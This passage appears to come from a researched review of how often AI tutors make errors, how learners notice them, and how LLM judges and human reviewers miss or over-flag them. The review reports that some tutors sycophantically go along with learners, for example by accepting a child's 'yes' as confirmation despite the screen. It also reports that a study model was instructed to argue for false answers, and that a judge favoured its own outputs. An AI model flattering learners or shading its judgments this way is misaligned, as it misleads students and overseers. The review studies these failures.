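| gave incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| skipped a required step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| gave too much information at once | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| gave the solution too early | 6.0% | 9.8% |

The harness probably reduced incorrect content, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 2.6 to 14.1 percentage points. The researchers think the rise in early answers is a side effect of discouraging the chatbot from asking too many questions. That is plausible, but with 100 people in each group, the 3.8-point rise could easily be chance.

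The chatbots in this experiment could see the names of the teachers' attached files but not their contents, and four of the ten mainly answered questions about a course's syllabus and rules. If a student asks for a due date that appears only in a missing file, the model can invent a date or say that it cannot confirm one. The harness encourages the model to say that it cannot confirm the date. It also encourages shorter replies, which contain fewer claims that could be false. Both effects are useful, but a physics tutor that already has the relevant textbook might improve less. The researchers did not test the instructions separately, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

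### Children learning to program

In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) found far more errors when children spoke to a tutor while programming in Scratch, a language in which they build programs from coloured blocks. In December 2025, a group of 23 children aged 9 to 13 at a German school worked on tasks such as making a cat walk in a square. The tutor was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that listens, speaks and views the child's screen. Its instructions included the task but no solution.

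The researchers coded all 1,170 of the tutor's replies about the tasks. Beforehand, one of them had tested the tutor alone on 24 projects, each with a typical mistake inserted.

| Tutor's replies | Test by an adult | Classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 79.8% | 63.8% |
| Imprecise or misleading | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Central factual error | 15.3% | 17.0% |
| Incorrect instruction | 7.3% | 19.7% |
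| Found a mistake that wasn't there | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Missed a mistake (share of replies concerning mistakes) | 15.7% | 61.5% |

In one factual error, the tutor told a child to look for the "repeat" block among the blue blocks, although it is orange. In another, it recommended "point in direction −90" for the down arrow, but that block turns the character left.

The tutor made central factual errors about as often in the classroom as in the adult's test, but it missed mistakes four times as often. The adult described each mistake aloud, in a quiet room with a studio microphone. The children usually gave short answers, most often "yes". In one exchange, the tutor took a child's "yes" as confirmation that two blocks fitted together correctly, although the screen showed they did not. The classroom also used a slightly newer version of the model, so the children's behaviour may not explain the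 whole difference. Still, an expert who tests a tutor by describing problems clearly may badly underestimate how often it will misdiagnose a learner's work.

The 61.5% is based on the number of replies, not the number of separate mistakes, so if a child's program stayed wrong for ten replies and the tutor overlooked the problem each time, the researchers counted ten misses. The share of replies that were fully correct ranged from 46% to 94% between children. One researcher, who also taught the classes, did most of the coding, and Jacobs and colleagues report no measure of agreement between coders.

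Speech adds other problems. *GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education* (2025), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, found that 119 of 416 pieces of spoken feedback (28.6%) were incorrect. When the tutor tried to give the correct result, it was wrong in 16 of 22 cases, and 12 of those 22 contained garbled or nonsensical speech. The tutor had particular trouble reading code aloud, which a written tutor would not need to do.

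### SmartTest, a criminal law tutor

The highest error rates per conversation come from SmartTest, a chatbot that Alimardani and Jane tested at the University of Wollongong in Australia (*GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, 2025). The classes took place in the second half of 2023 and used GPT-4-0613, a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

The researchers ran five rounds in criminal law tutorials. In the first three, students analysed an invented case, for example by arguing whether someone who took a bicycle had committed larceny. In the last two, SmartTest asked short questions, such as how much a guilty plea reduces a sentence. SmartTest's instructions always included a guide to the correct answers.

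| Round | Task | Conversations | With at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short case | 39 | 43.6% |
| 2 | More complicated case | 43 | 53.5% |
| 3 | More complicated case | 38 | 39.5% |
| 4 | Short questions | 26 | 26.9% |
| 5 | Short questions with answers of a few words | 32 | 6.3% |

Alimardani and Jane judged the conversations themselves and defined errors broadly to include false statements, confusing feedback and failures to correct a wrong or partial answer. They also counted replies that praised a partial answer and then supplied the full one, because a student might stop reading after the praise. They did not count replies that gave the answer away too soon.

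Short questions probably made the task easier, since the model had less to compare with the answer guide. But the researchers also improved the instructions between rounds, so the change of format may not fully explain the better results. Even the two rounds of short questions had very different error rates.

Both errors in the last round involved a question whose correct answer was "specific deterrence" and "rehabilitation". Two students answered "rehabilitation" and then "deterrence", and SmartTest accepted the second answer although it lacked the word "specific". When other students gave "deterrence" first, SmartTest told them they were close or asked them to try again. Alimardani and Jane had tried many possible answers before the class, but not in that order. Two errors in 32 conversations are consistent with a true error rate of about 1% to 21%.

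Alimardani and Jane later replayed five exchanges that GPT-4 had handled badly, using six models released in 2024 and early 2025. Five of the six scored higher than GPT-4 on average, by 0.1 to 2.0 points out of 5, and one scored lower. The researchers conclude that a newer model isn't necessarily better at every task, which is a good reason to retest a tutor after changing its model. But five exchanges with models that are now old are weak evidence of how a current model would perform as a law tutor.

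### Converting messages into conversations

Because errors add up over a conversation, a rate per conversation is normally higher than a rate per message. If each tutor message has probability q of containing an error, independently of the others, then for a conversation with n tutor messages:

share of conversations with at least one error = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The British LearnLM trial reported five errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.14%, but the audit apparently skipped the drafts tutors had approved unchanged. At that rate, about 1% of conversations with seven tutor messages, roughly the length of a chat in that trial, would contain at least one error (1 − (1 − 0.0014)^7).

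That is still only a tenth of the rate in *EduWild*, where conversations were shorter. The median conversation there had seven messages, three from the user and about four from the chatbot. At the LearnLM error rate, 0.6% of conversations with four tutor messages would contain an error. The *EduWild* rate of 10.1% implies that about 2.6% of chatbot messages were wrong, nearly 20 times the LearnLM rate. A LearnLM chat would need about 77 tutor messages to reach a 10% chance of an error, so counting by conversation instead of by message explains only part of the difference.

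The formula also makes the Scratch results easier to compare with SmartTest's. If 17.0% of replies contain a central factual error, about 53% of four-reply conversations would have at least one, which is close to the 53.5% published for SmartTest's worst round.

In *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026), instructors rated 75.3% of a course-specific model's answers to university mathematics questions as fully correct and another 12% as mostly correct. The error rate given below is the remaining 12.7%.

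| Tutor | Published rate | Over four replies | Who looked for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*) | 0.1% of messages | 0.6% | Tutors, in drafts they had changed |
| Teachers' chatbots (Liu and colleagues) | 10.1% of conversations | About 10% | An LLM judge |
| Mathematics assistant (*AI Meets Mathematics Education*) | 12.7% of answers | 42% | Instructors |
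| Scratch tutor (Jacobs and colleagues) | 17.0% of replies | 53% | Researchers |
| Voice tutor (*GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education*) | 28.6% of feedback | 74% | Researchers |
| SmartTest (Alimardani and Jane) | 6.3% to 53.5% of conversations | Not converted | Researchers |

The converted figures are rough because errors tend to cluster. A tutor that misreads a problem may repeat the mistake in its next three replies. When errors cluster, fewer conversations contain an error than the formula predicts, though each affected conversation contains more.

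### Why the rates still differ

LearnLM's error rate was probably low partly because its prompt contained a diagnosis of the student's mistake as well as the correct answer. The LearnLM Team says this partly explains the good results, and that the trial is limited evidence about subjects such as history or literature. SmartTest also had the correct answers, but it had to work out what was wrong with each student's answer. The Scratch tutor had to diagnose mistakes without a solution, from a child's few words and a view of the screen.

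This supports the case for expert-written materials, but a correct answer alone may not be enough. The model also needs reliable information about what the learner did, which is easy to supply for a multiple-choice question and much harder for a legal argument. In Scratch, a program could supply it by passing the model the child's actual blocks instead of a picture of them.

The subject being taught also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from how easily people notice errors. Students preparing for the GRE could press a button to dispute an answer while practising on problems written by AI tutors. Northcutt and colleagues report that students disputed about 11% of the mathematics problems they answered with GPT-5.4 mini, the most disputed tutor, but fewer than 1% of verbal problems with any tutor. Disputes are not confirmed errors, so the models may have made more mistakes in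 mathematics, or students may have been readier to challenge a number than an interpretation of a passage. In mathematics, tutors whose practice problems experts preferred tended to receive fewer disputes, which suggests that the complaints had some basis.

Newer models generally make fewer errors on the same task. Current models rarely fail on problems like those in Pardos and Bhandari's study, where ChatGPT's hints from 2022 failed 32% of the time. But the setting can matter more than the model's age. GPT-4, given the lecturers' solutions, made errors in 7% of its written feedback on the Munich statistics exam in January 2024. The Scratch tutor used a newer model, from late 2025, but had a central factual error in 17% of its replies. So a school can't assume a tutor will be accurate just because its model is new.

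The number of errors found also depends on who is looking. The Scratch study compared each reply with a recording of the screen, which gave the researchers a good chance of noticing a missed mistake. Tutors in the LearnLM trial had to notice errors while helping students. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students reported five mistakes by human tutors and five by AI tutors, including correct answers marked wrong and problems that were too easy. These equal counts don't establish equal accuracy, because students wouldn't report a false explanation that convinced them.

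A single error rate therefore can't show whether tutors need checking, because the value of a check depends on the setting. Suppose Khan Academy's judge stopped 59% of wrong messages and 5% of correct ones. At the 2.6% error rate that *EduWild* implies for the teachers' chatbots, it would stop about 15 wrong messages and 49 correct ones in every 1,000. At the Scratch tutor's 17%, it would stop about 100 wrong messages and 42 correct ones. The judge was built for written mathematics and might do worse on a child's Scratch program, but with the same accuracy it would be much more worthwhile there than in the teachers' chatbots.

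## Whether learners notice errors and what the errors cost them

A wrong message does little harm if the learner recognises it as wrong. Two 2025 experiments deliberately gave people false content, and their results seem to conflict. In one, errors cut scores by at least half, but in the other, people learned more from feedback that always contained an error than from no feedback.

### Errors planted in a statistics chatbot

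Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. The 177 participants worked through practice problems, using the chatbot as much as they liked, and also had an online textbook and search engines. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

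Learners had, on average, only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while a group that encountered none got 60% to 66% of the same problems right.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but probably not most of them. If those who noticed scored as well as the group shown no errors, then no more than half can have noticed, because a larger share would have raised their group's average above 30% even if everyone else in it had scored zero.

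The study was a quasi-experiment without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though a gap of 30 points or more is a lot for such differences to explain. The practice scores are a better measure of an error's immediate effect than of what a learner remembers a month later. Li, Song and colleagues conclude that undetected errors harmed both learning and learners' belief in their own ability.

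The average loss depends on how often errors occur. If errors affected one practice problem in ten, roughly the share of conversations with incorrect content in *EduWild*, a loss of 35 points on those problems would lower a learner's average practice score by 3.5 points.

Errors would not harm all learners equally. Scores dropped most among women and people who knew less about the subject. People with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which gives beginners little protection. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. People who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

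Li suggests that instructors might withhold the chatbot until students have learned the basics, for example until they are revising for a test. That should reduce the harm, but it also leaves beginners, who often need the most help, without the tutor.

### Wrong feedback that beat no feedback

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. All the learners worked on twelve mathematics problems in an online tutoring system. Three groups received feedback written by a language model, with hallucinations in 0%, 50% or 100% of the pieces, and the fourth received none. Each of the three lessons had two test questions, which learners answered before and after the lesson.

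Learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always correct or always contained an error, and both groups gained significantly more than the group without feedback. The group given feedback with errors spent more time on the tasks and was more confused than the group without feedback.

The researchers do not list the group with 50% errors among those that improved significantly. This is weak evidence that occasional errors are worse than constant ones. Each group had only about 63 people, so a real gain could easily have missed significance. A significant result in one group but not in another also doesn't establish a difference between them.

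Learners who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate, so they evidently noticed some of the errors. It is unclear whether they also found the feedback less useful, because the study's abstract contradicts itself. It first states that the group with 100% errors rated its feedback more useful than the other feedback groups did, but later that perceived usefulness declined with more errors.

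Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners detected the errors, spent longer on the feedback and thought about it more deeply. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly. A direct test would require some learners to spend the same extra time on correct feedback.

### What each study compared

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different comparisons. Li, Song and colleagues compared learning from a chatbot that made errors with learning without those errors. The surprising result from Steinbach and colleagues comes from comparing faulty feedback with no feedback. Both results can be right if a faulty explanation is worse than a correct one but better than none. For example, a learner could still pick up the method from feedback that sets up an equation correctly but contains an arithmetic error.

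The argument against checking replies before learners see them depends on how much harm a wrong reply does compared with no reply. Steinbach and colleagues tested this directly, and in their experiment wrong replies helped learners on average. The 30-point loss in the statistics study is more relevant to a school choosing between a checked and an unchecked tutor, because the alternative to a wrong reply is then a correct one. The Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues can't settle the matter because its results don't separate the effects of errors from those of copying.

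The studies also measured different things. Li, Song and colleagues scored practice problems that learners solved while they had access to the faulty chatbot, so learners could put a false statement straight into an answer. Steinbach and colleagues tested learners after each lesson, when they had had time to notice errors.

Repeating the same test questions probably raised everyone's scores somewhat, because learners had already thought about them once. The group without feedback also saw the questions twice, so repetition alone can't explain why the group with 100% errors did better than that group. However, because the test reused the same questions, the gain doesn't show that learners could solve new problems of the same kind. Those who puzzled over faulty feedback may only have remembered how to answer particular questions.

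### Errors that are easy or hard to see

*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of automatic marking, suggests that learners notice some kinds of error much more readily than others. Students on an introductory programming course explained in plain English what a piece of code did, and a program marked each explanation right or wrong. The program was a simple statistical classifier, not a language model, and was about 87% accurate. To produce more errors, the researchers set it to mark every answer to two problems right and every answer to two others wrong.

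Thirty-six students completed an online survey, and 29 worked through the problems in an interview. Both groups then answered slightly altered versions of the same problems. Interviewers asked students whether they thought their answers were correct. Students in the survey could press a button if they thought the program had made a mistake.

| Student's answer and mark | Noticed the wrong mark: interview | Noticed the wrong mark: survey | Later version correct: interview | Later version correct: survey |
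|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, marked right | – | – | 78% | 77% |
| Right, marked wrong | 78% | 53% | 73% | 32% |
| Wrong, marked wrong | – | – | 37% | 32% |
| Wrong, marked right | 32% | 4% | 28% | 10% |

Students usually noticed when the program rejected a correct answer, but seldom when it accepted a wrong one. The 4% figure is too low, because 17 of the 36 students in the survey said they hadn't reported every error they noticed. Even so, the contrast is striking, because the program showed model answers and usually a diagram of the code whatever mark it gave. In the survey, the typical student looked at this material for only 7 seconds after a wrong answer was marked right, but for 14 seconds after a correct answer was marked wrong.

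Wrongly accepting an answer harmed later performance even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as students' confidence and question difficulty. Wrongly rejecting one clearly harmed performance only in the survey, where the percentages come from just 19 cases. Li, Hsu and colleagues think interviewees were better protected because they had to explain their thinking aloud.

When an AI tutor misses a mistake, it falsely reassures the learner, just as it would by marking a wrong answer correct. The children who used the Scratch tutor probably had little reason to suspect that it was missing so many of their mistakes. Learners should find it even harder to notice when a tutor agrees with their mistake, because they have asked for that answer. If the tutor rejects a correct answer, the learner at least has a reason to look again.

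The two 2025 experiments may therefore have had different results partly because the errors were easier to notice in one than in the other. A beginner in statistics may not be able to tell a false statement from a true one, but a mathematics learner can compare a faulty explanation with their own working and may find that the two don't match.

### What learners already know

Some of the evidence suggests that learners who know more notice more errors. In the mathematics experiment, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising inaccurate feedback. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review, cites a study by Prather and colleagues in which stronger novice programmers could ignore an AI tool's poor suggestions, while struggling students could be misled further.

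However, prior knowledge did not significantly change how much Steinbach and colleagues' learners gained. In the marking study, stronger students were worse at noticing that the program had accepted a wrong answer, and their later performance fell more. Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that these students were more confident in their wrong answers. Knowledge probably helps learners question what a tutor tells them, but confidence makes it harder for them to question a tutor who accepts their answer.

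Learners also do much better when someone asks them to look for errors. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave 38 engineering students four short physics solutions written by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong, and asked whether each was correct. All the students had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or electromagnetism. They rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time, even though these contained mistakes that GPT-5.1 made in most of 100 attempts at the same question.

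The students also rejected correct solutions 21% of the time. If 2.6% of a tutor's messages were wrong, as the *EduWild* results imply for the teachers' chatbots, students who rejected messages at the same rates would reject about 24 wrong messages and 205 correct ones in every 1,000. The more often students used AI, the less accurately they judged the solutions, but this link is uncertain because it is based on 38 students and four solutions.

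Deutsch and Oca's 92% and the statistics study's 15% measure different abilities. Deutsch and Oca's students only had to decide whether a solution was right. Learners in the statistics study were trying to understand a topic and finish the problems, and had to decide for themselves when a reply was worth checking. Most learners who use an AI tutor are in the same position.

### Constant and occasional errors

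Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that seeing the correct answers affects whether people lose trust faster in a tutor that is always wrong than in one that is occasionally wrong.

Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never. The last discussion tested how much people still relied on it.

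When people saw the correct answer after each discussion, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't see the correct answers, the model that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, and the researchers found no sign that people had learned which model to trust. People generally relied heavily on the model at first and relied on it less only once they had evidence that it was wrong.

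In the first experiment, which showed people the correct answers, a model that had been right in only half of the discussions could still persuade them of false claims more often than chance. The experiment had 21 participants, and the model's arguments were meant to persuade them, unlike an ordinary tutor's honest mistakes. Still, the result suggests why occasional errors could be harder for learners to handle than constant ones. Learners can come to discount everything from a tutor that is always wrong, but if it is only sometimes wrong, they can't tell from its record which replies to discount.

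This would also fit the mathematics experiment if the learners could find out the correct answers. Two of the researchers, Pardos and Bhandari, had earlier tested ChatGPT's hints with software that marked learners' answers and could reveal the correct one. If the later system did the same, people whose feedback always contained an error would have repeatedly seen evidence that the feedback was wrong. A student doing homework with a chatbot may get no such evidence until the teacher returns the work.

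Noticing one mistake may not make a learner cautious. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, 27 computer science students worked with two tutors, believing one was human and the other was an AI, although the same person wrote both tutors' messages. Students thought less of a tutor after noticing a mistake, but they usually explained away or downplayed the mistake, especially if the tutor admitted it.

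The supposed AI tutor told one student that an explanation of some code was conceptually correct when it said the opposite of what the code meant. The student noticed only after seeing the model answers, and called the mistake "expected" because AI "doesn't remember a lot". The supposed human tutor first marked another student's correct answer wrong, and that student remarked, "We humans make mistakes." Both reactions are reasonable after a single error, but a learner who excuses every error this way may never conclude that the tutor is unreliable. The study did not test whether the students checked later messages more carefully.

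### Mistakes that learners know are there

Teachers sometimes use false content deliberately. In a faulty worked example, a teacher might tell pupils that somebody went from 3x + 5 = 20 to 3x = 25 and ask them to find and explain the mistake. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites work by Booth and colleagues on such examples in algebra. Their work suggests that studying and correcting wrong solutions can give learners a deeper understanding than studying correct ones alone.

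The value of faulty examples in teaching is sometimes a reason to worry less about AI tutors' errors, but pupils given such an example know that it contains a mistake, and the teacher has chosen one worth discussing. An AI tutor would present 3x = 25 as a correct step. Its errors can also be useless for teaching, like the stray birds and fishes in the Munich exam feedback.

The mathematics learners whose feedback always contained an error may have ended up doing something similar to the classroom exercise. Once they realised that the feedback was unreliable, they could have started looking for its errors. This is a guess, but it would explain the extra time, the confusion and the gain.

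Teachers can get the benefit without misleading anyone if they set such exercises openly. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* recommends that students practise repeatedly on a mix of AI output, including some that is correct, subtly wrong, or correct for the wrong reason. Correct examples matter because Deutsch and Oca's students were already too ready to reject correct output.

### Warnings, hedging and shorter replies

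Most AI tutors rely on a notice that they can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested such a notice with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils solved pairs of linear equations with help from a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some saw a message saying that Maddox can make mistakes and asking them to think critically about the guidance. The others saw one asking them only to read Maddox's messages carefully.

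Pupils who saw the warning asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many errors they made or how long they spent on each step. The researchers did not report test scores because many pupils missed the final test when classes were cancelled.

The warning clearly changed pupils' behaviour, but it is hard to call the change an improvement. Maddox's hints came from expert-written rules and contained no planted errors, so the experiment couldn't show whether warned pupils were better at noticing errors. Warned pupils also asked Maddox itself for more hints. With a tutor that made mistakes, pupils who did this would see more errors, unless they compared the hints with another source.

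Making learners trust a tutor less may not change how much they use it either. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes eight students who reported low trust in AI but relied on it heavily, mainly because it was always available and they could use it anonymously. They trusted human experts more but were reluctant to ask them, partly for fear of being judged. The sample is too small to show how common this pattern is, but it is a plausible reason for warnings to have little effect.

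Changing the chatbot's replies worked somewhat better. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues followed up their statistics study by testing a chatbot that wrote shorter replies and one that always expressed uncertainty. Learners who received the shorter replies were better at detecting logical errors, probably because there was less text around the faulty step, but they did not consult other sources more often.

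Learners whose chatbot expressed uncertainty adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. When a chatbot sounds unsure about everything, learners can't tell which replies are wrong, so some may stop using the correct ones too. Li, Song and colleagues conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible and that learners need to stay engaged after they stop relying on the chatbot. A tutor would be more useful if it expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong, but the software would first have to identify which replies were likely to be wrong.

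Letting learners test an answer themselves looks more promising than asking them to be careful, given how much people's judgement improved in Jones and colleagues' experiments once they saw the correct answers. A programming student can run the tutor's code, and an algebra student can substitute x = 5 into the original equation. But if the software can run the same test, it can often stop a faulty reply before the learner reads it.

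## What automatic and human reviewers miss

When software can't test a reply by running it, the errors an LLM judge or a person misses depend partly on what they can compare it with. This matters most for outdated statements.

### Documents that are no longer in force

To catch an outdated statement, a reviewer has to check whether its source still applies. Developers can give an LLM judge a record of which documents have replaced which, but such records are rarely complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested how judges perform when these records are incomplete.

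They took 48 replacements from the index of RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet. In October 2008, for example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the standard for sending email. Each test question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the judge had to check an answer. For each replacement, the researchers wrote one wrong answer and three correct ones:

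- The wrong answer cited the old document for a date after its replacement.
- One correct answer cited the new document for the same date.
- Another cited the old document for a date before the new one existed.
- The last cited a different old document, which a newer one had amended but not replaced.

The researchers gave the judge the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but removed any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement. They counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason. The test also included correct answers about earlier dates, to detect a judge that rejects anything old. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 errors but also rejected 43 of the 48 correct answers.

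With a complete record, the four judges in the main test each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a simple program that looked up each document in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught, and how many of the 48 amended documents it wrongly called replaced.

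| Judge | Caught: texts only | Caught: incomplete record | Caught: record and warning | False alarms: texts only | False alarms: incomplete record | False alarms: record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Every judge caught fewer errors when the record was incomplete, even though the judges still had both texts. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge approved the answer without comment. The judges also caught fewer errors when the researchers removed a second random selection of replacements from the record. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not help the judges catch the errors they had missed.

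When warned that the record might omit replacements, three of the judges regained nearly all their catches, but most of their false alarms also returned. Shah and colleagues infer that these judges went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record. Some of the false alarms were defensible, because an amendment can introduce a new version of a standard that a reader might prefer to cite. When the judges had the option to report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, but the others did so for three or fewer.

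The test used technical standards, not lessons, so these rates may not apply to a course. Still, a course builder could reasonably have a program look up each cited document first, then have the judge read the texts without being told what the record contains. Going by the published counts, this would have caught 47 of the 48 errors with either Gemini or GPT-5.5 as the judge. With the incomplete record in their prompts, Gemini caught 25 and GPT-5.5 caught 33. The false alarms would remain unless somebody had confirmed that particular documents were current.

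This arrangement works only if the judge has the newer document, and a course collection may contain just the 2018 handout on `scipy.histogram`. The two documents may also need to look alike. When their titles were nearly identical, the judges caught 29 to 33 of 33 errors from the texts alone, but when the titles differed they caught 2 to 13 of 15. A handout called "Histograms in SciPy" does not look much like the NumPy page that should replace it.

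### Judges of teaching text

Experts don't always agree on what counts as an error in teaching text, which makes it hard to test a judge. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding*, with short messages that advised pupils on how to approach an essay. Three models wrote 594 messages, using records of how 66 Australian pupils aged 12 to 15 had worked on the task. The researchers counted a message as a hallucination if it clearly broke the model's instructions, for example by contradicting the information supplied about the pupil.

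When experts independently labelled 81 of the messages, their agreement by Cohen's kappa was −0.09, slightly worse than chance. Kappa can be this low when errors are rare, even if the experts give most messages the same label. For example, two experts who each flagged seven of the 81 messages, with none in common, would agree on 83% of the labels and still score −0.09.

After discussing their differences and revising the rubric, the experts agreed perfectly on another 81 messages, so their initial disagreement was probably about what counts as an error. A clearer definition might also have helped the Campus AI teachers, whose agreement Beauchesne and colleagues put at a moderate 0.54. But the experts may still have missed errors, since the final rubric covered only apparent ones.

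The experts found errors in 48 of the remaining 432 messages. LLM judges then had to choose between a faulty message and a clean one written from the same prompt. GPT-4-Turbo picked the clean message 70% of the time, while Gemini-Pro (52%) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (48%) did no better than guessing.

Even the 70% may have little to do with finding errors. GPT-4-Turbo preferred its own messages to the other models' about 76% of the time, roughly 25 points more often than the other two judges did. The experts found no errors in its messages, so it wrote the clean message in 48 of the 80 pairs. A judge that favoured its own messages 76% of the time and guessed on the other pairs would have scored about 66%.

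GPT-4-Turbo did better at the narrower task of identifying which study processes a message supported, such as keeping track of time. It matched the experts' labels 93% of the time when given the finished message as a separate task, but only 83% when it labeled a message as part of writing it. All three models are now old, but separating the checking from the writing still seems sensible.

### Too many false alarms

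An automatic check can also reject many acceptable hints. In *Generating in-context, personalized feedback for intelligent tutors with large language models*, Reddig, Arora and MacLellan (2025) evaluated GPT-4's hints on college algebra errors. They found that 35% of the hints were too general, were incorrect or gave away the answer, leaving 65% acceptable. But only 35% of the feedback passed an automatic check of its helpfulness. If both figures describe the same hints, the check rejected at least 30 of every 65 acceptable ones, or 46%.

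False alarms are also a problem for LLM judges in commercial use. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, whose AI tools are used by millions of teachers, uses such judges to look for faults in its tools' output. The judges check the output after delivery, so they don't block any of it. Over six months they made 2.5 million evaluations and raised 140,000 flags, 94% of which a second judge did not confirm. The second judge could be wrong too, but when the team checked 4,002 flags from a set of test cases, only 24 (0.6%) were real faults.

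The team then rewrote the rubrics to ignore borderline faults, chose a model for each criterion, and often required several runs of the same judge to agree before raising a flag. On the same test cases, the revised judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real. They also caught all 570 examples in a set of blatant failures. That result doesn't show how many subtle errors they miss, and a tutor's false explanations are often subtle. Ignoring borderline faults probably causes the judges to miss more of these errors.

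In another incident, a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the tools' output had not become less accurate. If the judge had been used to filter replies, it would have blocked almost nine out of ten from reaching learners. A developer therefore needs to retest a filter whenever its model changes.

False alarms are especially hard to avoid when the error is rare. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested whether models notice when a student reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, which happened in 1.6% of cases. At that rate, even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, would raise about 4.3 false alarms for every real case it found.

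### What the judge sees

Many of MagicSchool's judges receive only the tool's reply, without the user's message or the earlier conversation, because extra text can overload the model. The reply alone is enough to spot an answer that stops halfway, but not a misdiagnosis or sycophancy. Even judges that see the whole dialogue often disagree about whether a tutor gave in to the learner because, as Kasneci and Kasneci note, politely giving in can look like good teaching.

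Reviewers can catch errors they would otherwise miss when they have more reference material. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge flagged a faulty answer once it could also read the three source passages. Preliminary experiments in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* suggest that a marking scheme that includes the expected reasoning helps models find flawed reasoning behind correct answers.

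A well-defined question helps too. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), GPT-5-mini and a consensus of human annotators disagreed on only three of 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. In one, a student had applied √a√b = √ab to negative numbers. GPT-5-mini treated the student's attempt to compare methods as evidence of understanding, but the annotators thought the error was unresolved. The small number of disagreements is encouraging, but agreement on whether a student has understood something doesn't show that an automatic judge would catch a tutor's false statements.

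### Errors that the writer and the judge share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much shared errors distort the results when one model judges another's answers. It used the judge's own answers as the answer key, so a wrong answer counted as correct if both models had made the same mistake. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the same provider. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns of the same problem when one GPT model checks another's clinical text.

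Adding judges from other developers helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten judges made the same errors. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

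Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. With a correlation of 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges, which a developer would most like to use, even when they came from different providers.

Errors that judges share can also mislead a company choosing between two tutors. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors. The researchers recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify these errors.

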